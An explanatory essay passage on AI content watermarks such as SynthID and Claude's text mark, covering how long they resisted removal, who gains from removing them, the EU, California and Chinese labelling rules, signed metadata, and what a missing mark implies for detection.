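It is harder to say how long a watermark lasted than how long a game's copy protection did, because a game is either cracked or not, while a watermark can fail on some pictures and survive on others. SynthID's picture watermark lasted just over 20 months if UnMarker, presented at a security conference in May 2025, counts as the first defeat. If a defeat means removing the watermark from every picture tested with little visible damage, it lasted three years, until Cao and colleagues' results.

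Both figures make SynthID look better than it is. For much of that time, only selected testers could use Google's checking service, and researchers can't demonstrate that they have removed a mark unless they can check for it. A longer hold time may partly reflect how long outsiders had to wait for a detector.

Google can train a new encoder and decoder, and Gowal and colleagues planned for several versions of the mark. Switching to a new version resembles renewing AACS keys and has the same limit, because pictures already online keep the old mark. A new version would probably also do little against attacks like UnMarker, which don't depend on the details of any one version.

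Claude's text watermark would look much weaker by the standards of a cracking forum. Reports of projects to remove it appeared within days of the August announcement. Anthropic was then still describing the watermark as a feature of future models and hadn't released a detector, so nobody outside the company could have shown that a removal tool worked. But researchers already knew that thorough paraphrasing defeats this kind of watermark, so its hold time was arguably zero.

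A more useful measurement would be the share of watermarked texts still detected after a stated amount of editing, at a stated false-alarm rate. Independent researchers could now measure this for Claude, since they can apply for access to Anthropic's detector.

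## Who gains by removing an AI watermark, and who gains by keeping it?

A pirate wants the game, film or song itself. Someone who removes an AI watermark already has the picture or text and can use it freely, so they gain only the ability to hide where it came from. How much that is worth depends on the person. It is worth nothing to someone sending a friend an AI-drawn birthday card, but a student facing expulsion for cheating might value it at far more than the price of a game.

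A watermark also has to be removed from each output separately, whereas one cracked copy of a game serves every pirate who downloads it. A cleaned essay helps only the student who hands it in, so N in the formula for when an attack pays counts outputs instead of users. A cheap tool can do most of the work. After researchers had built the faster of their attacks on SynthID, cleaning each additional picture cost a small fraction of a cent.

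People can also avoid the watermark by using a model that doesn't add one. The output may be worse, but a shop that wants an ordinary product description would hardly notice.

### Who bothers to remove a mark?

Most people who use AI probably have little reason to hide it. They leave the mark in because they don't know about it or don't care, so it works as an automatic label that a platform or search engine can read. Nobody has measured the size of this group directly. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) mentions a survey in which 30% of ChatGPT users said they would stop using it if it watermarked its answers, which implies most of the others would tolerate a mark.

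Students and marketers often have only a weak motive to remove a watermark. A student may want to pass off an AI essay as their own but won't spend a weekend removing the watermark. Light editing usually doesn't remove it, so the student would have to get another model to reword the essay, and some won't bother unless a website does this at the click of a button.

Marketers who want a watermark removed may have done nothing dishonest. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a press office that has Claude tidy or translate an announcement its own staff wrote. The office may fear that journalists will detect the watermark and dismiss the announcement as machine-written. Removal tools will therefore have some honest customers, which makes them harder to suppress than tools that only cheats would want.

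Propagandists and fraudsters have the strongest motive to remove a watermark, and they will use whatever works, including unmarked models on their own computers. A watermark catches the careless ones but adds little to the costs of the rest, who already pay for fake accounts and stolen identities.

### Who pays for marking?

An AI company needs very little computing to add a text watermark. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude's watermark doesn't slow the model down, lengthen its answers or raise its price. A company also has to build and run a detector, but its main worry is losing customers.

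OpenAI developed a text watermark years ago and decided not to release it. According to Fábrega and colleagues, the company worried about false alarms, about stigma for people who use AI to write in a second language, and about how easily users could remove the mark. Some observers suspect that the survey's 30% figure also influenced the decision.

Suppose two companies run equally good chatbots with ten million users each, and 30% of users would switch to avoid a watermark. If only one company watermarks its output, it could lose three million users to the other. If both do, those users have no equally good service to switch to. Each company might be willing to watermark its output if the other did too, but neither wants to go first.

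Most of the benefits of a watermark go to people who don't pay the company for them, such as teachers, editors and voters. The company also benefits, because it can recognise its own output when it collects text to train a new model, and a mark might help it show that a rival has distilled its answers. These gains haven't been enough to make text watermarks common. Fábrega and colleagues argue that policy may have to drive adoption because marking seems unlikely to suit the companies' business interests.

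OpenAI's later decisions fit that argument. On 5 October 2026 it announced that it was extending its marking to text in the European Union, and said it was doing so to comply with EU law. Anthropic began marking Claude's text because of the same law, but marks it worldwide.

### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers (the companies that put AI systems on the market) to mark AI-made or AI-altered sound, pictures, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work across different companies' systems) as far as is technically feasible.

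The rule took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A large company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. If it expected to lose 30% of its income, or €3 billion, by marking its outputs, it would save money by paying the fine. But people who say in a survey that they will leave often stay, and regulators can do more than fine a company once. The law probably changes companies' behaviour mostly by binding their rivals too, so that no company has to start marking before the others do.

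The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists exceptions to the duty to mark AI outputs for source code, very short strings of characters and standard editing. The Act also requires businesses that publish deepfakes to label them visibly, but it does not require this of a private person who makes one and posts it on social media.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, sets out how providers can comply. Signing is voluntary. Independent experts wrote the Code and concluded that no single kind of mark was good enough for pictures, video, sound or text in files such as PDFs. For these, signatories must therefore use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly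 150 English words).

Under the Code, marks should survive cropping, compression, translation into another language and back, and recording through the analog hole. The Code also lists paraphrasing among the ordinary changes a mark should withstand. Current text watermarks often don't survive paraphrasing, so much depends on how regulators interpret "technically feasible".

Signatories must offer a free detector, although they may restrict the one for plain text to verified experts such as fact-checkers, researchers and schools. If they replace a detector, the new one must still read their old marks. This lets them replace a weak watermark and still detect marked content that is already online.

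Someone who finds a suspicious picture doesn't know which company's detector to try. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that signatories must therefore make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They could build a shared detector, send queries to one another's detectors, or put a public "signpost" in each file that identifies the right one. A signpost would also show an attacker which watermark to target.

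By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission. Its list doesn't include xAI, Midjourney or DeepSeek. The law also applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU, but they have to demonstrate compliance another way.

Open-weight models are harder to cover. The law firm William Fry notes that the rule applies fully to open-source AI systems, but that companies supplying only a model are just encouraged to build marking into it. Someone who downloads only the weights and runs them at home may never deal with a provider that has to add a mark.

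### Signed metadata, and how it gets lost

The metadata layer usually follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Google, OpenAI and Sony. For an AI picture, it works roughly like this:

1. The AI company writes a short record stating which system made the picture and when.
2. Its software calculates a fingerprint of the picture and adds it to the record.
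3. The company signs the record with a secret key and attaches it to the file.
4. Anyone can check the signature with the company's public key, and check that the fingerprint still matches the picture.

Signed metadata can hold much more information than a watermark, and letting anyone check the signature doesn't help forgers, because checking it doesn't reveal the signing key. But anyone can delete the metadata without changing how the picture looks.

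Platforms often delete the AI record from uploaded pictures without meaning to hide anything. They shrink and recompress the pictures to save storage and load pages faster, and the new file may not include the record. Many also strip metadata on purpose because it can reveal private details, such as where someone took a photo. To keep the AI record, a platform would have to handle it separately, and until recently it had little reason to do so.

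OpenAI had attached this metadata to its pictures since 2024. In its 19 May announcement, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that uploads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format could destroy the metadata. It added SynthID because a watermark in the pixels can survive many of these changes. A reader who has only the watermark can still learn that OpenAI's tools made the picture, but not the details the metadata would have provided.

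### Rules on removing marks

The American ban on circumvention in section 1201 does little to stop people from removing AI watermarks, because a watermark on an AI picture doesn't control access to it. Fábrega and colleagues examined 43 bills and laws on AI labelling, nearly all of them American, from the three years to January 2025. Some would have made removing a label a crime, but only seven of the 43 became law.

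California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the European rule. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) says the act requires a hidden mark in AI-made images, video and sound, but not in text. At first the act applied only to providers with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that an amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September, effective immediately.

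The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) deals with two of the gaps described above. From 1 January 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data from files, as far as technically feasible. Websites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer systems that don't add the required marks. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for a platform, so a violation lasting a year would cost it about $1.8 million. A large platform could easily afford that, but it could also face a court order. The hosting rule makes unmarked models harder to find but doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

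China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden labels in file metadata. They cover text as well as pictures, sound and video.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the marking rule cover text? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must platforms keep the marks? | The Code only encourages it | Large ones must keep standard provenance data from January 2027 | Platforms must check for metadata and label what they find |
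| May users remove them? | The Code has providers forbid tampering with metadata in their terms of use | The Act has no general ban on ordinary users | Nobody may maliciously remove labels or supply tools for doing so |

A ban on removing watermarks is hard to enforce against users because removal leaves little evidence. Investigators who find an unmarked AI text can't easily tell whether someone removed the watermark or the model never added one. A ban on removal tools is easier to enforce because their makers have to advertise them. The European Code forbids its signatories to market such tools, but the people most likely to sell them have no reason to sign.

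### What a missing mark means

When OpenAI's public checking tool finds no mark in a picture, it doesn't rule out that OpenAI's models made it. An example shows why this caution is necessary. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 texts, 3,000 of them written by AI. Half of the AI texts carry a readable mark, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the human texts.

| | Mark found | No mark found | Total |
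|---|---|---|---|
| AI texts | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Human texts | 7 | 6,993 | 7,000 |
| Total | 1,507 | 8,493 | 10,000 |

When the detector finds a mark, it is right 99.5% of the time. But AI wrote 1,500 of the 8,493 texts without a mark, so finding no mark only lowers the publisher's estimate of the chance that a text is AI-written from 30% to about 18%. To bring that chance below 1%, nearly 98% of all AI texts would need a readable mark.

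A positive result is also less reliable where AI texts are rare. If AI wrote only 100 of the 10,000 texts, the detector would find about 50 of them and wrongly flag about ten human texts, so about one in six accusations would be false.

The example treats all AI texts alike, but dishonest users are more likely to remove marks. Suppose 100 of the 3,000 AI texts are frauds and only five of those still have a mark. Then five of the 1,507 marked texts are frauds, compared with 95 of the 8,493 unmarked ones. An unmarked text is over three times as likely as a marked one to be an AI-written fraud, so a publisher would be wrong to trust unmarked texts more.

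### A lock or a label?

In *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, the American security specialists Gleichauf and Geer (2024) warned early on against relying on watermarks. They drew on the history of computer security, in which defeating a protection often takes fewer resources than building it. They expected attackers to alter a text repeatedly and test each version with the detector, and they doubted that anyone could force users of open-source models to take part in watermarking. They urged governments to avoid choices that would be hard to reverse.

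They also cited the principle that a defence should never fail silently. AI watermarks can fail this way, which is a serious weakness. A text that has lost its watermark looks like any other text, so an AI company may not know how often removal succeeds or which tool people are using. When someone cracks a game, by contrast, the crack usually appears online and the publisher knows within hours. Pay-television companies could buy a pirate card and study it.

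Gleichauf and Geer's point about cost is less convincing for text, because rewording an essay takes the user some effort and marking it takes the provider almost none. The European Code also addresses some of their concerns by letting providers replace today's techniques with better ones. It requires detectors to work together, which they had worried would be difficult with many competing companies. But the duty to mark is now law, and they would probably have preferred governments to wait.

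Gleichauf and Geer were looking for a conclusive test of whether AI wrote something, and watermarks don't provide one. They thought an uncertain answer might be acceptable in education, where the stakes are lower than in national security. But a false accusation is still serious for a student, so a school should treat a detected mark as a reason to talk to the student and look at their drafts.

A watermark can be useful even if it doesn't catch everyone who hides their AI use. If AI companies add watermarks by default, people who don't care about hiding AI use will leave them in, and a large amount of material will be labeled. A photo library could then sort its uploads, and a search engine could tell readers that a picture came from an AI tool. A watermark that survives on half of AI texts still informs the readers of those texts, whereas copy protection that half of attackers can break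 is nearly useless, because one successful attacker can supply everyone else.

Default marks can also help people estimate how common AI writing is. If the publisher in the example knew that about half of AI texts kept their marks and that the detector wrongly flagged one human text in a thousand, it could estimate from the 1,507 flagged texts that AI had written about 3,000 of the 10,000, without identifying the 1,500 or so that had lost their marks. The estimate would be too low if removal became more common without anyone noticing, so researchers would have to keep measuring what share of AI texts still carry a readable mark.
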